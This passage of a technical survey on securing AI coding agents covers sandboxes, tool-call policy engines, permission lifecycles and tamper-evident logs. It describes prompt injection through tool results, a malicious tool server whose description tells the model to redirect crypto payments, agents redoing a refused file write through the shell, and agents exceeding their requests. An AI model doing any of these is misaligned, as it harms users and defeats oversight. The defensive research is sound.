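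Reviewers that are language models are harder to classify, because they run outside the agent but read text that it controls. The two that Li and colleagues tested blocked the action whenever they failed, as described earlier, though only after one to three minutes of retries. They refused only one harmless action, on a test file, which Claude Code's reviewer called "irreversible local destruction". The refusal message also said that the agent could try another tool, which is poor advice when the refusal is justified.

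Still, a reviewer can detect problems that no fixed rule covers, such as an email to a permitted address that contains somebody's medical history. It is most useful where it can only refuse actions. If a strict policy already blocks the worst actions, a reviewer fooled by an attacker does no more harm than having no reviewer. Claude Code partly works this way, since it still shows a prompt when a rule requires one, even if a model is reviewing the other actions.

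### Sandlock: a frozen policy and a live one

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a Linux sandbox for agents' commands. The sandbox uses Landlock and seccomp to freeze the rules that can easily be written before a program runs in the kernel. It leaves rules that depend on what the program does to a supervisor, a separate process outside the sandbox.

The frozen rules cover which folders the command may read or write, which system calls it may never make, and which other processes it may contact. For everything else, the kernel pauses the system call and notifies the supervisor. The supervisor can then see the server's address, a new program's arguments or the details of a web request before deciding whether to allow the call.

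Like the launcher described earlier, Sandlock creates a child process that restricts itself before running anything. The child also waits for the supervisor to be ready before it starts the command, so no untrusted code runs unsupervised.

If a supervisor checks the server's address in a paused call and then lets the call continue, another thread could change the address after the check. Sandlock's supervisor avoids this race by copying the address once, checking the copy and using it to make the connection itself. When it can't make a decision safely, it refuses the call.

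This solves two problems that Landlock alone couldn't solve for the upgrading agent. The supervisor can allow a single registry by looking up its address when the sandbox starts and permitting only that address. It can also tell downloads from uploads by passing web traffic through a local proxy that checks each request's method and path. For encrypted traffic, this check works only if the command trusts a certificate that Sandlock installs. Otherwise the supervisor can check only which server the command reaches.

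The supervisor can also tighten the rules during a run. The operator supplies a function that Sandlock calls at certain events, such as the start of a new program. Installing packages needs the network but running their tests usually doesn't, so the function can cut off the network when the test program starts. Wang and Zheng warn that a program's name is only a signal, because hostile code can rename or rewrite a tool. A malicious installer might never trigger the change. The most important limits should therefore apply from the start of the run, with later tightening as extra protection.

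Only the part in the kernel is strictly a one-way restriction. The supervisor's rules are only as reliable as the supervisor, because the kernel wouldn't stop a faulty supervisor from approving a connection it should refuse.

Agents may start dozens of short commands a minute, so startup time matters. A trivial command took about 6 milliseconds in Sandlock, about 5 of which were overhead, while Docker took roughly 44 times as long. These are medians of 20 runs on one computer. Sending a small network message and getting a reply took 55 microseconds when the supervisor handled the traffic, up from 20, but the difference is negligible compared with the time a model takes to respond.

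Wang and Zheng trust the Linux kernel, the supervisor and the software that runs the agent (the harness), so they do not consider attacks on them. Trusting the harness is the shakiest of these assumptions for a coding agent, because a harness that edits files with its own tool does so outside the sandbox. The harness can apply the Landlock rules to itself, but the supervisor can only watch a child process. Sandlock will not run on kernels older than Linux 6.12, which is the right choice for untrusted code. It passed all ten of its tests of permitted and forbidden actions, which shows that the rules work as written, but none of the tests was a serious attempt to escape the sandbox.

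### Checking tool calls against a policy

To an operating system, sending an email appears as a connection to a mail server. In the harness, it appears as a request to send a particular message to a particular person, so a policy engine there can enforce rules about recipients, amounts and approvals. Four recent systems do this in different ways.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a policy made of rules about tool names and arguments, and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Suppose a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary on Slack, so the model proposes also allowing the tools for reading mail and posting messages.

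Each proposed policy *P′* then goes to a solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can all be true together. The solver looks for a tool call that *P′* allows and the current policy *P* forbids. If no such call exists, *P′* adds no permissions (*P′ ⊆ P*) and the change takes effect automatically. Otherwise, the change needs approval. To guarantee that automatic changes never add permissions, a proposal that swaps one permission for another must also count as an expansion. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks with hostile instructions hidden in tool results, only 6% of changes needed approval.

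*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile text in a tool result may lead Progent's update mechanism to relax the policy. The solver addresses this risk as long as someone reads the requests for approval, but the objection still applies when Progent is set to approve every expansion automatically.

Palumbo and colleagues built FORGE, which allows or denies an action based on what led to it. It records every message, tool call and result in a graph, linking each event to those that may have influenced it. Operators write rules in Datalog, a simple logic language in which every query on a finite set of facts has an answer. One rule denies any action that sends something outside and depends on both untrusted text and a secret. FORGE follows the links backward as far as they go, so it catches a secret that has passed through several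 messages or agents. In one trial deployment, a rule stopped a coding agent from pushing code until security scans had covered every recent edit, and the same rule would suit the upgrading agent.

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) confines an agent's tools instead of checking each call. Many agents connect to tool servers, which are small programs that follow the Model Context Protocol standard. AgentBound gives each server a manifest, like an Android app's, that lists the kinds of access the server needs. The user then approves particular folders and websites, and the server runs in a container that blocks everything else. A language model can draft the manifest from the server's code. Of 96 projects whose developers received a draft, 17 accepted it, 4 rejected it, and most didn't reply.

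*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes the Open Agent Passport, a signed statement of what an agent may do and within what limits. A hook sends each tool call to a policy engine before the call runs, and denies the call by default if it can't reach the engine.

| System | Attacks that succeeded without it | Attacks that succeeded with it | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, on AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% | Little loss of useful work |
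| Progent, on the benchmark ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% | Little loss of useful work |
| FORGE, on AgentDojo | 14.1% | 0.9% | Ordinary tasks completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5% |
| AgentBound | Not reported as a rate | None of 9 that exceeded the manifest | About 0.6 milliseconds or less per operation |
| Open Agent Passport | 74.6% under a loose policy | 0% of 879 attempts under a strict one | About 53 milliseconds per decision |

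The rows aren't comparable because Progent and FORGE started from very different baseline rates on AgentDojo, and FORGE's baseline already included a defence that repeats the user's request after each tool result.

FORGE's results show most clearly how security can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. A filter that limited the agent to a list of relevant tools let 3.1% of attacks through and completed 73.4% of ordinary tasks. FORGE's main policy let only 0.9% of attacks through, but task completion fell by about 11 percentage points. A stricter policy let 0.6% through and completed only 33.2% of tasks. For an agent that books meetings, the simple filter might be the better choice. On a customer-service benchmark, though, FORGE raised the share of airline tasks completed from 74.7% to 81.5%, apparently because each refusal came with a reason and the agent corrected its mistake. The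 effect on task completion therefore depends on how well the rules fit the job.

AgentBound stopped every attack on files, networks or commands that exceeded the manifest's permissions, but none that stayed within them. One malicious server was presented as only telling the time, but its description contained an instruction for the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments made through a different tool. This attack broke no file or network rule, so the container did not block it. AgentBound also relies on Docker and the kernel being secure, and it installs each server's package before restricting the network.

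The Open Agent Passport reports the most striking result, but its comparison is the weakest. People tried to talk an AI banking agent into making forbidden transfers, for a prize of up to $5,000. They succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts under the loose policy and in none under the strict policy. But Uchibeke describes the strict policy in one place as having "zero capabilities, $0 limit", and in another as allowing transfers to listed recipients. If the agent had no permission to transfer anything, no attack could have succeeded, and the policy would also have blocked every honest customer's transfers. Participants also chose which level to attack, and Uchibeke founded the company that ran the test and develops the system's reference implementation. The test does show that persuading a model doesn't help an attacker if a working check refuses the call. This protection assumes that the harness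 always calls the hook and that nobody has tampered with the engine.

### What about an agent that adapts?

These tests mostly measure whether hostile text can get an agent to make one bad tool call. They provide much less evidence about an agent that keeps trying different ways to reach a forbidden result, or just to finish its task. For example, a policy engine that checked only Gemini CLI's file tool would have counted each refused write as a success, even when the model then made the same write through the shell.

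Each of these systems has gaps in what it checks. Palumbo and colleagues guarantee nothing about code that opens its own network connection instead of using a monitored library. They also exclude any policy that lets the agent change the policy or the monitor. The Open Agent Passport checks each call separately, so many small payments could together exceed a limit that each one stays under. Uchibeke plans to track totals in a later version. An agent that can try thousands of calls and read the reason for each refusal has a good chance of finding such gaps.

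The attackers in the tests were also limited. FORGE's runs on AgentDojo used GPT-4o, which is far less capable than current models, and a standard attack that didn't adapt to FORGE. The people attacking the banking agent did adapt their attacks, but mostly through conversation, and they couldn't see the policy. Rashidi found that researchers almost never test sandboxes and permission systems against each other on a shared benchmark. None of the permission systems in the survey addressed agents that, without meaning harm, do more than the user asked. In one study, this happened in up to 17.1% of cases.

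One advantage of a fixed rule over a model's judgement is that it blocks a forbidden call no matter how many times an agent tries it. It is unclear whether the agent could still reach a forbidden goal by a route the policy misses. To measure that, a test would have to give a strong model the policy, a forbidden goal and plenty of time, then check the state of the machine and the accounts instead of counting blocked calls.

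## How does an agent's life differ from that of a process?

A kernel restriction ends with its process, but an agent's job can outlast many processes. The harness may restart overnight, the conversation may grow longer than the model can read at once, and the provider may replace the model, but the user still thinks the same agent is doing the same job. The kernel has no rule for what should happen to the agent's permissions in these cases, so whoever builds the harness has to supply one.

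### Fork, exec and exit

After a fork, the child starts with almost everything its parent had, including its user account, open files and kernel restrictions. A few rights don't carry over. For example, the child doesn't inherit direct access to hardware ports and has to request it itself, according to the Linux manual's *fork(2)*.

Exec clears the process's memory, but the process keeps its process ID (PID) and its Landlock and seccomp restrictions. According to the manual page Ubuntu distributes, its file descriptors also stay open unless the program has marked them to close.

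When a process exits, the kernel closes its descriptors, frees its memory and discards its restrictions. Any children still running keep their own restrictions. The kernel may later give the same PID to an unrelated program, so a grant recorded against a PID could apply to the wrong program.

An ordinary process never comes back after it exits, so the kernel can safely throw its restrictions away. Agents come back all the time.

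### Ten events in an agent's life

The table compares what should happen to a grant with what happens if the harness relies only on kernel restrictions.

| Event | What should happen to the grant | What a process-bound restriction does |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Someone entitled to do so grants what the task needs | Nothing, until the harness applies it |
| Spawning a subagent | The subagent gets an equal or narrower grant | Covers a local child process, but not a subagent on another machine |
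| Context reset | Nothing changes | Holds, because the process continues |
| Close | Session-long grants end and the others pause | Disappears |
| Resume | The harness checks every grant again and reapplies every limit | Doesn't come back |
| Scheduled wake-up | Same as resume, with tighter limits if nobody is present | Usually absent, because a scheduler starts a new process |
| Change of model | Limits stay, and someone reviews permissions that relied on the old model's judgement | Holds if the process continues, but the kernel has no record of the change |
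| Move to another host | The old host's grant ends before the new host's begins | Stays behind |
| Copy | One copy keeps the grant, or someone divides it | Depends on how the copy is made |
| Retirement | Every grant, token and scheduled task ends | Ends with the process, while tokens and schedules remain |

Kernel restrictions work best in a context reset, when the harness clears or summarises a conversation that has grown too long. The reset can lose a rule that someone gave only in the conversation, but the process continues under the same restrictions.

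A scheduled wake-up is riskier. If the operating system's scheduler starts the agent, the new process isn't a child of the restricted one, so it inherits none of its limits. It may also start when nobody is around to notice.

Moving an agent to another machine can change what a grant means. A rule that allows writing to a folder identifies the folder by its path, and the same path on the new machine may lead to something else.

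Whether a copied agent keeps its restrictions depends on how it was copied. A forked process has the same restrictions as its parent, but an agent started from a copy of only the session's files has none. Some services copy a whole running machine. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one, E2B, whose snapshots include memory and running processes and can each start several new machines. Such copies should keep the kernel restrictions, but they also keep access tokens and unused approvals. If the original held an approval good for *k* uses, *n* copies could use it *nk* times in total unless the server counts the uses.

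### From Monday to Thursday

Suppose that on Monday the upgrading agent downloads three packages, and the harness then cuts off its network access and restricts its writes to the working copy. The tests fail, and the developer closes the laptop, which ends the process. The developer resumes the session on Thursday, but by then the provider has replaced the model with a newer one.

The Landlock ruleset and the seccomp filter, the strongest limits on the agent, were in the kernel's memory and are gone. The conversation, the agent's notes, the approvals saved in settings files and any unexpired access tokens are still there, because most of what allowed the agent to act was on disk. Unless the harness reapplies the lost limits, the agent has more freedom on Thursday than it had on Monday evening, although nobody decided to give it more.

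*Always-On Agents* names the principle that this breaks. Authority monotonicity means that stored information may influence an action only if a current, unrevoked authority covers it, and that authority may narrow over time but never silently broaden again. If *A(t)* is the set of actions the agent is authorised to take at time *t*, and *N* is what someone entitled to do so has newly granted between *t₁* and *t₂*, then:

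*A(t₂) ⊆ A(t₁) ∪ N*

This principle is looser than a one-way restriction, because it lets permissions grow if somebody decides they should. It is also harder to satisfy, because it has to hold across every restart, copy and move. An agent that forgets everything between tasks has no old permissions to misuse, so according to the survey, only agents with lasting state can break the principle.

Few researchers have worked on this. Of the survey's 435 works, 72 are about authority. That count is rough, because the coders' agreement on this kind of label was 0.74 and the collection doesn't include every work in the field. But the searches targeted work on governance, so they probably overstate its share.

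A harness can follow the principle on resuming by starting with

*A(Thursday) = A(Monday) ∩ C*

where *C* is what the current policy allows for this job. If the operator banned one of the three packages on Wednesday, the agent can't install it on Thursday, even though the session still contains the approval. Monday's limits also hold until somebody lifts them.

The harness also has to store the reason for each limit with the grant, because a kernel ruleset doesn't record reasons. If the harness cut off the network only while the tests ran, the agent should get access back to look for other versions, but not if the developer cut it off because one of the packages looked suspicious.

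The formula also doesn't account for the newer model. Permission to write in the working copy can stay, because the kernel enforces its boundary whatever the model does. But someone should review the permission to choose replacement packages without asking, even if the new model is better on average, because the developer may have granted it after watching the old model choose carefully.

### Does resuming the work renew the mandate for it?

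A session records where the work stopped, but not whether anyone still wants it done. For that, the harness needs a mandate, a record of who approved the job, what they approved, and when or under what conditions the approval ends.

Suppose the team decides on Wednesday to keep the old packages until after a release. Nobody revokes any grants, because people who postpone a job rarely think about its permissions. On Thursday the agent resumes, fixes the tests and submits the upgrade for review. Each permission it uses is still valid, even though the team has postponed the work it was granted for.

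This mattered less when people did the work themselves, because someone who logged off also stopped working. Agents continue while their users are asleep or on holiday, and designers build sessions to survive interruptions. Access tokens that expire at least force the agent to ask the issuer for a new one, which gives the issuer a chance to refuse, but the issuer has to check the mandate at that point. If it checks only that the old token was genuine, the agent can keep renewing its permission for a cancelled job indefinitely.

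Scheduled tasks have the same weakness. *Always-On Agents* points out that an action authorised last week may no longer be permitted today, and that the few benchmarks in this area test whether an agent remembers to act, not whether it still has permission to.

An agent that must check its mandate will stop in the middle of legitimate work if the service that stores mandates is down or someone forgot to extend the mandate. This is annoying but easy to notice, whereas an agent that continues a cancelled job may go unnoticed for days. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent read and run tests if it has checked recently, but require a new check before it publishes anything or spends money.

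Someone also has to record that a job is over. Teams are more likely to do this if the mandate is tied to something they already close, such as the ticket that requested the upgrade.

### Going back to an earlier state

Many agents let the user return to an earlier point if the agent makes a mistake. Wu and colleagues examined 12 systems that do this and sorted them by what they restore. Some restore the conversation and task progress, some the project's files, and some a whole running machine. None reverses effects on the outside world, such as sent messages and completed payments.

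Restoring an earlier state can therefore produce a combination of states that never existed before. Wu and colleagues give the example of an agent that removes malware from a project, scans the result and records that it passed. If the files return to their earlier state but the record doesn't, the agent has a genuine record of a pass, but for files that nobody scanned. Similarly, an approval can come to cover package versions that the developer never reviewed. Wu and colleagues replayed 347 recorded tasks on five systems and found that failures of this general kind were common in all five systems, though the pattern varied with what each system restores.

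Single-use approvals are especially at risk when an agent restores an earlier state. If the agent used the approval after that state was saved, its restored memory shows the approval as unused. *ACRFence* (2026) proposes that a used credential must stay used, whatever the agent restores. In its tests with Claude Code and a Qwen model, all 10 runs that restored an earlier state repeated an irreversible action, and none of the 10 runs without a restore did. Servers often mistake the repeated request for a new one because, as *Always-On Agents* explains, the model writes it slightly differently the second time.

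The record of used approvals and withdrawn grants therefore has to be stored where a rollback can't revert it. The best place is usually the server that accepts the approvals and grants.

### The agent as a process

One way to avoid these problems is to make the agent's life match that of a process. *Quine* (Ke, 2026) runs every agent as an ordinary Unix process. Agent frameworks usually run several agents inside one program and use their own code to isolate and schedule them. Ke argues that agents should instead rely on the operating system, since operating systems have done these jobs for five decades. In Quine, the PID identifies the agent and its command-line arguments contain its task. The agent starts subagents with fork and finishes with exit.

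Quine uses exec to reset an agent's context. Before its context fills up, the agent saves its progress in files or environment variables, then replaces itself with a fresh copy that has the same task and an empty context. In one trial, an agent read 178,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) with nine resets. Loading the whole text at once failed on five of eight samples, while reading it in stages worked on all eight. Ke presents these results as demonstrations that the design works, not as benchmarks.

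This has advantages for permissions. The kernel limits the whole agent, including the code that talks to the model, and any Linux restriction that survives exec also survives a context reset. Changing the model doesn't loosen these restrictions either, because the model is a remote service that keeps no state between calls.

But Quine also inherits the permissive defaults of processes. Every child gets a copy of its parent's environment variables, where developers often keep credentials, so a subagent may receive a credential that nobody meant to give it. An agent normally keeps its task when it calls exec, but it can also replace itself with a different program with different arguments. The task description therefore can't limit what the agent may do.

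Ke acknowledges that a process on one machine can't represent an agent spread over several, and that conventional rollback doesn't let an agent undo its file changes while keeping what it learned from them. Quine's agent also stops existing when the laptop in the Monday example shuts down, so Thursday's process is a new agent that reads the old one's notes. This is fine for sorting a log file, but for a job that lasts a week, somebody still has to decide which of the old agent's limits apply to the new one.

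### An operating system for agents

Sharma and Shah (2026) take the opposite view in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*. They write that the process is "only one component of the overall lifecycle" and may restart or move while the agent's identity persists. They also point out that neither Linux nor Windows has a built-in way to delegate a permission for one goal. They propose a layer above the kernel that keeps a lasting record of each agent, including its grants and any revocations, and uses the kernel to enforce them.

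In this design, an agent keeps its record while it is suspended or waiting for an event. To retire an agent, the system cancels outstanding tool calls, revokes the agent's tokens, closes its sessions and writes a final audit entry. If it can't cancel a call, it records what someone will have to repair. Few harnesses do much of this today, and the most likely result is leftover tokens and scheduled tasks.

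In *Towards an Agent Operating System*, a paper from IBM, Steinder and Franke (2026) propose redefining identity. A PID, user account or cloud service account stays the same while the agent's goal, model and skills change. They argue that authorisation should depend on all of these, as well as on the current step of the job and the data the agent has already read. No standard for this exists yet.

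Some of the session designs described earlier take past access into account, but including the goal is riskier. If an agent's permissions follow from its goal and it can revise that goal, it can revise its own permissions. Including the goal would be safe only if it came from a record that the agent can't change.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) presents a working system along these lines. An agent may load new skills, write its own tools and start children, but none of this gives it new permission over existing files or accounts. Each action needs a matching grant, which a person's approval can't replace, and must also stay under the task's ceiling and satisfy the approval rules and the budget.

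Zhang's rules for life events are also more exact than those in the other proposals. When the system copies an agent from a saved state, it compares the saved grants with the current ones. It removes any that have expired, have been revoked or allow only a limited number of uses, so copying can't restore a revoked grant. It also discards actions that were waiting to run. If a crash leaves it unclear whether an action took effect, the system marks the outcome as unknown and doesn't blindly repeat the action. In long jobs that the system supervises, an action that switches the agent's tools or providers pauses the job until someone has looked at it, with a narrow exception for loading a skill.

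Zhang's format shows how a software update could change a grant by accident. In an older version, an empty list of permitted effects meant no restriction. In the current version, it means that the agent may do nothing. The system keeps the old meaning for old records, which preserves what their writers intended. But an operator who knows only the new format could think that an old record forbids everything when it forbids nothing. It would be safer to require someone to confirm such records before an agent resumes under them.

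In one evaluation, the system completed all 33 tasks, with no unauthorised effects and no wrongly refused actions among the 119 cases counted for each. Zhang describes the results as specific to the tested configuration. The system controls only actions that pass through it, because it isn't a kernel-level sandbox.

### Identity, memory and code

Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, define the agent by what lasts:

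*P = (I, M, B)*

*I* is the agent's identity record, *M* is its memory and unfinished work, and *B* is its "body", meaning its code, prompts, tools and policies. The model, the harness, the machine and the chat channel are replaceable. By this definition, Thursday's agent is the same agent as Monday's, even though it has a new process and a new model.

However, these three things are mostly files, and anyone with access can copy files. Two copies would have the same name and the same memories. Zhao and Zhao therefore add that only one of them may have the authority to continue the agent's work, or as they put it, "Copying memory does not copy authority". To move an agent, the software goes through six steps:

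1. Stop giving the old copy new work, and raise the authority epoch, a number that only ever goes up.
2. Save the identity, memory, code version and pending tasks. Passwords and keys can stay behind.
3. Check that the saved files are intact and that the new machine can do what the tasks require.
4. Connect the agent to the new machine's services and credentials.
5. Install the saved state, without accepting any work yet, and open fresh sessions.
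6. Run final checks, take a new epoch, sort out any actions whose outcome is unclear, and resume the tasks.

The epoch stops an old copy from acting after the move. Each running copy holds the number it started with, and the software compares that number with the current one before it sends a message or causes any other outside effect. Suppose the upgrading agent runs on a laptop under epoch 8, and the move to a desktop raises the epoch to 9. If a leftover process on the laptop then tries to submit its work under epoch 8, the software refuses. The desktop picks a number higher than any it has used itself and any that arrived with the saved state:

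*e_new > max(e_local, e_imported)*

This works like the version counter that stops someone from replacing a signed policy with an older one.

The weakness is that only the agent's own software checks the epoch. The two machines don't share a lock, so the laptop stays inactive only because the move marked it that way. An operator can remove the mark, but is supposed to confirm first that the desktop copy isn't running. Outside services such as Slack or a package registry never check the epoch. Zhao and Zhao acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover a detached or malicious copy with credentials that work independently. Stopping one would require the outside service to reject old epochs, someone to revoke the credentials, or every action to go through a separate authority.

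The epoch won't protect the registry from an old copy of the upgrading agent that still has a publishing token on the laptop. The move should include giving the desktop a new token and revoking the laptop's. Otherwise, the epoch mainly prevents accidents, such as two honest copies both doing the same job.

A move can also increase what the agent can reach, for example if the desktop has credentials that the laptop lacked. Zhao and Zhao say that such a gain should require authorisation, not follow automatically from the move. If a capability is missing, the software should stop the action rather than quietly switch to another service.

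The tests were small. One established agent moved from a laptop to a desktop and back, then switched from Codex to Claude Code and from Slack to Telegram. It kept its identity, memory and 22 past task identifiers. The main study moved an agent back and forth between Codex and another agent service, Muse. The study consisted of one qualifying run, five ordinary round trips, five comparison runs without a move and one planned interruption. All the ordinary runs succeeded on the first attempt, and the interrupted one recovered and rejected an outdated reply. Old copies refused to run after each of the study's 14 exports.

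An operator supervised every run and relayed messages to Muse by hand, and the tasks were simple arithmetic. No test included a detached copy with its own credentials or a crash during an outside action. The tests show that the record-keeping works when all the software cooperates, but they didn't cover the more dangerous case where some of it doesn't.

### What should a grant be bound to?

There are six main candidates, and each has a cost:

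| Bound to | When the grant ends | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Process | The process exits | Someone or something has to issue it again after every restart |
| Session | The user deletes the session or it expires | A session can last for months, so resuming it may revive permissions for forgotten work |
| Task | Someone closes the task or a deadline passes | Someone has to define the task and remember to close it |
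| Agent identity | The agent retires | Permissions from separate jobs pile up, and copies share the identity |
| Model version | The provider replaces the model | Work stops at each update, and the version may be hard to verify |
| Person | The person withdraws it or loses the right to give it | It covers everything the agent does for that person, and work stops if they leave |

Binding a permission grant to a model version is harder than it may seem. Zhao and Zhao recorded which models they had requested, but couldn't independently confirm which ones the providers ran, and they never learned which model Muse used. Operators who rely on hosted models are often in the same position. It is therefore better to treat the model version as a reason to review certain permissions than to make the whole grant depend on it.

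The task is the best basis for most grants because it most closely matches the reason someone gave the permission. It also keeps the agent from carrying permissions into its next task, as it could if the grant were tied to its identity. The grant should also name a person who can answer for it, because a task can't approve anything. If the developer leaves the company, the upgrade should wait until a colleague takes it over. A nightly security scan has to keep running, so it is better for its grant to name a role, such as the head of the security team, and pass to whoever holds that role next.

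The process is still the right place to enforce the grant on a local machine, because nothing above the kernel can confine an agent as firmly. Each new process should receive its restrictions from the task's record before it does any work. If the agent can move or be copied, its identity and epoch determine which copy may use the grant.

Permissions and restrictions also need different lifetimes. A permission should end as soon as the task closes, the person who granted it loses the right to do so, or its deadline passes. A restriction on a job should last until every process, session and copy working on that job has finished. A system that relies only on saved files and kernel restrictions does nearly the reverse, because the approvals stay on disk after the restrictions have gone.

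On Thursday, the harness would look up the upgrade's ticket before it gave the agent any tools. If the ticket was still open, it would start a new process under Monday's limits and the current policy, and ask the developer whether the newer model may choose packages on its own. If the team had closed the ticket on Wednesday, the developer could still open the session and read what the agent had done, but the agent couldn't act.

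## How can a change to a permission be detected afterwards?

An investigator who suspects that somebody widened an agent's permissions needs a reliable record of the earlier limits. The harness can restore those limits only if it has the same record. Tallam connects this to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle that if a system can't prevent a break-in, it should at least record it reliably. The agent's own transcript is a poor choice for this record because some coding agents can rewrite theirs.

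### What to record about a grant

Several parts of a useful record are hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file or message. Changing one character gives a different hash, and nobody can feasibly find another file with the same one. For the upgrading agent, the record might look like this:

| What to record | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved it | The developer, with a signature | An approval from someone not entitled to give it |
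| The exact text approved | "Run the tests with these three packages", plus a hash of the packages | An old approval applied to new code |
| A hash of the policy | The policy file in force on Monday | An edited or replaced policy |
| Agent and model version | A hash of the prompts and tool list, and the model's name | A changed agent using an old grant |
| The time | A timestamp from an outside service | A backdated or expired approval |
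| Each decision | Every call the harness allowed or refused | Uses the approver never had in mind |
| Each later change | The permissions before and after, and who changed them | A wider permission that nobody approved |

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a format for recording changes to permissions. Each record contains the old permissions, the new ones, the event that triggered the change and the party responsible. Replaying the records in order shows which permissions were in force at any moment.

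This format also allows a simple test for missing records. If change *i* starts from permissions *Bᵢ* and ends with *Aᵢ*, then *Bᵢ₊₁ = Aᵢ* should hold for every *i*, and the last *A* should match the policy now in force. If the last record leaves the upgrading agent with downloads only, but the live policy also allows uploads, somebody must have changed the policy without recording it.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a rule depends on a field missing from all the relevant log entries, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent followed the rule, however many other events the log covers. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) finds such a gap in AIMS, an IETF working group's draft on agent identity. The draft's seven minimum log fields include the action requested but not details such as an email's recipient. A log with only those fields could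 show that the upgrading agent uploaded a package, but not which one.

It also matters which system recorded the approval. In a hypothetical example from Zhao, a firm states that a person approves every external email. The agent's chat interface logs a confirmation for one email, but the server that issues permissions has no matching grant. The confirmation shows only that the agent's own software registered a click under someone's account. AIMS likewise says that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

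### Hash chains

All of this is worth little if someone can quietly edit the record. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If *eᵢ* is the content of entry *i*, ∥ means joining two pieces of text, and *H* is the hash function, the entry's hash is

*hᵢ = H(eᵢ ∥ hᵢ₋₁)*

The hashes in this example are invented and much shorter than real ones:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
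|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developer allows downloads | none | a41 |
| 2 | Developer refuses uploads | a41 | 7c9 |
| 3 | Agent downloads three packages | 7c9 | e02 |

If someone changes entry 2 to "Developer allows uploads", its hash changes from 7c9 to, say, 35d. Entry 3 still contains 7c9, so the two no longer match. Replacing 7c9 with 35d in entry 3 would change that entry's own hash, so every later entry would have to be updated too.

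An attacker who can write to the whole log can change an entry and quickly recompute all the later hashes, which leaves a consistent chain with false content. A hash chain therefore protects old entries only if somebody else has kept a later hash, such as e02, for comparison.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested a hash chain by altering a log of 10,000 synthetic events at ten positions. The chain exposed edits and deletions at nine of them. It missed changes to the last event because no later entry contained that event's hash. It also exposed none of ten forks, in which the log splits into two versions that are each consistent.

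### Keys that change after every entry

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, addressed the case where an attacker takes over the machine that stores the log. The machine starts with a secret key *K₁*, and a trusted machine elsewhere keeps a copy. In simplified form, the logging machine does three things for each entry:

1. It computes a tag, *tᵢ = HMAC(Kᵢ, hᵢ)*, and stores it with the entry.
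2. It computes the next key, *Kᵢ₊₁ = H(Kᵢ)*.
3. It erases *Kᵢ*.

Like a macaroon's chained tags, the scheme relies on a function that nobody can run backwards. An attacker who breaks in after entry 40 finds *K₄₁* but can't work out *K₄₀* or any earlier key. If the attacker edits entry 12, its tag will be wrong, and the trusted machine can detect this by recomputing every key from *K₁*. The full scheme also encrypts each entry under a key that changes in the same way, so the attacker can't read the old entries.

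The attacker can write anything from entry 41 onward and give it a valid tag. The attacker can also cut the log off at entry 30, which the trusted machine can detect only if it has other evidence that the log should be longer. The scheme also requires the logging machine to have been reliable at some point before the break-in. If the harness writes the log and has been unreliable from the start, there are no reliable entries to protect.

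Some agent services take snapshots of a running machine, and a snapshot made after entry 10 contains *K₁₁*, from which an attacker can compute every later key. The keys should therefore be on a separate logging machine that nobody restores along with the agent.

### Merkle trees

A hash chain is slow to check if an auditor cares about only one entry. To confirm that entry 12 belongs to a chain of a million, the auditor has to recompute nearly the whole chain up to a trusted hash. A Merkle tree makes this much faster by combining the hashes in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until a single hash, the root, is left. For four entries, where *hᵢ* is now just the hash of entry *i*, the root is

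*R = H(H(h₁ ∥ h₂) ∥ H(h₃ ∥ h₄))*

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the log's keeper supplies *h₄* and *H(h₁ ∥ h₂)*. The auditor hashes entry 3, combines the result with those two hashes and checks that the answer is *R*. The auditor doesn't have to see any other entry. Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a proof for one entry among a million contains 20 hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes long.

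Crosby and Wallach described efficient tamper-evident logs built from such trees in 2009. Certificate Transparency then used the same kind of tree for public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The keeper of such a log can also prove with a few hashes that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged.

Bindschaedler and colleagues build a hash tree for every 100 events and link each tree's root to the previous one. In their test, the chain missed edits to the last event, but the tree exposed them because the recorder had already sealed a hash of that event in it. Until a batch fills, only the chain protects its events.

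The keeper of a tree can still build a second one with different entries and show each to a different reader. To prevent this, Bindschaedler and colleagues publish the roots on a public blockchain, where every reader sees the same ones. Their verifier then detected all ten forked trees. They estimate that publishing the roots for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a network that runs on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At one event a second, an attacker would have up to 100 seconds to alter an event before its root was published.

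A blockchain is useful mainly when two organisations are in dispute and have no third party that both trust. A single company with an upgrading agent can more simply store the roots on a server that another team controls.

### What can an outside witness catch?

A server or blockchain that stores a log's hashes is one kind of outside witness. Another kind makes its own record of what the agent does, as a package registry does when it lists every upload. They catch different problems:

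| Problem | Chain or tree alone | Changing keys | Witness that stores hashes | Witness that records actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits an old entry and recomputes the rest | No | Yes, if the entry predates the break-in | Yes, if a stored hash covers it | Yes, if it recorded the event |
| Someone cuts off the end | No | Only if the checker knows the log's length | Yes, back to the last stored hash | Yes, for events it recorded |
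| Readers get different logs | No | Not after the break-in | Yes, if they compare with the same witness | Yes, for events it recorded |
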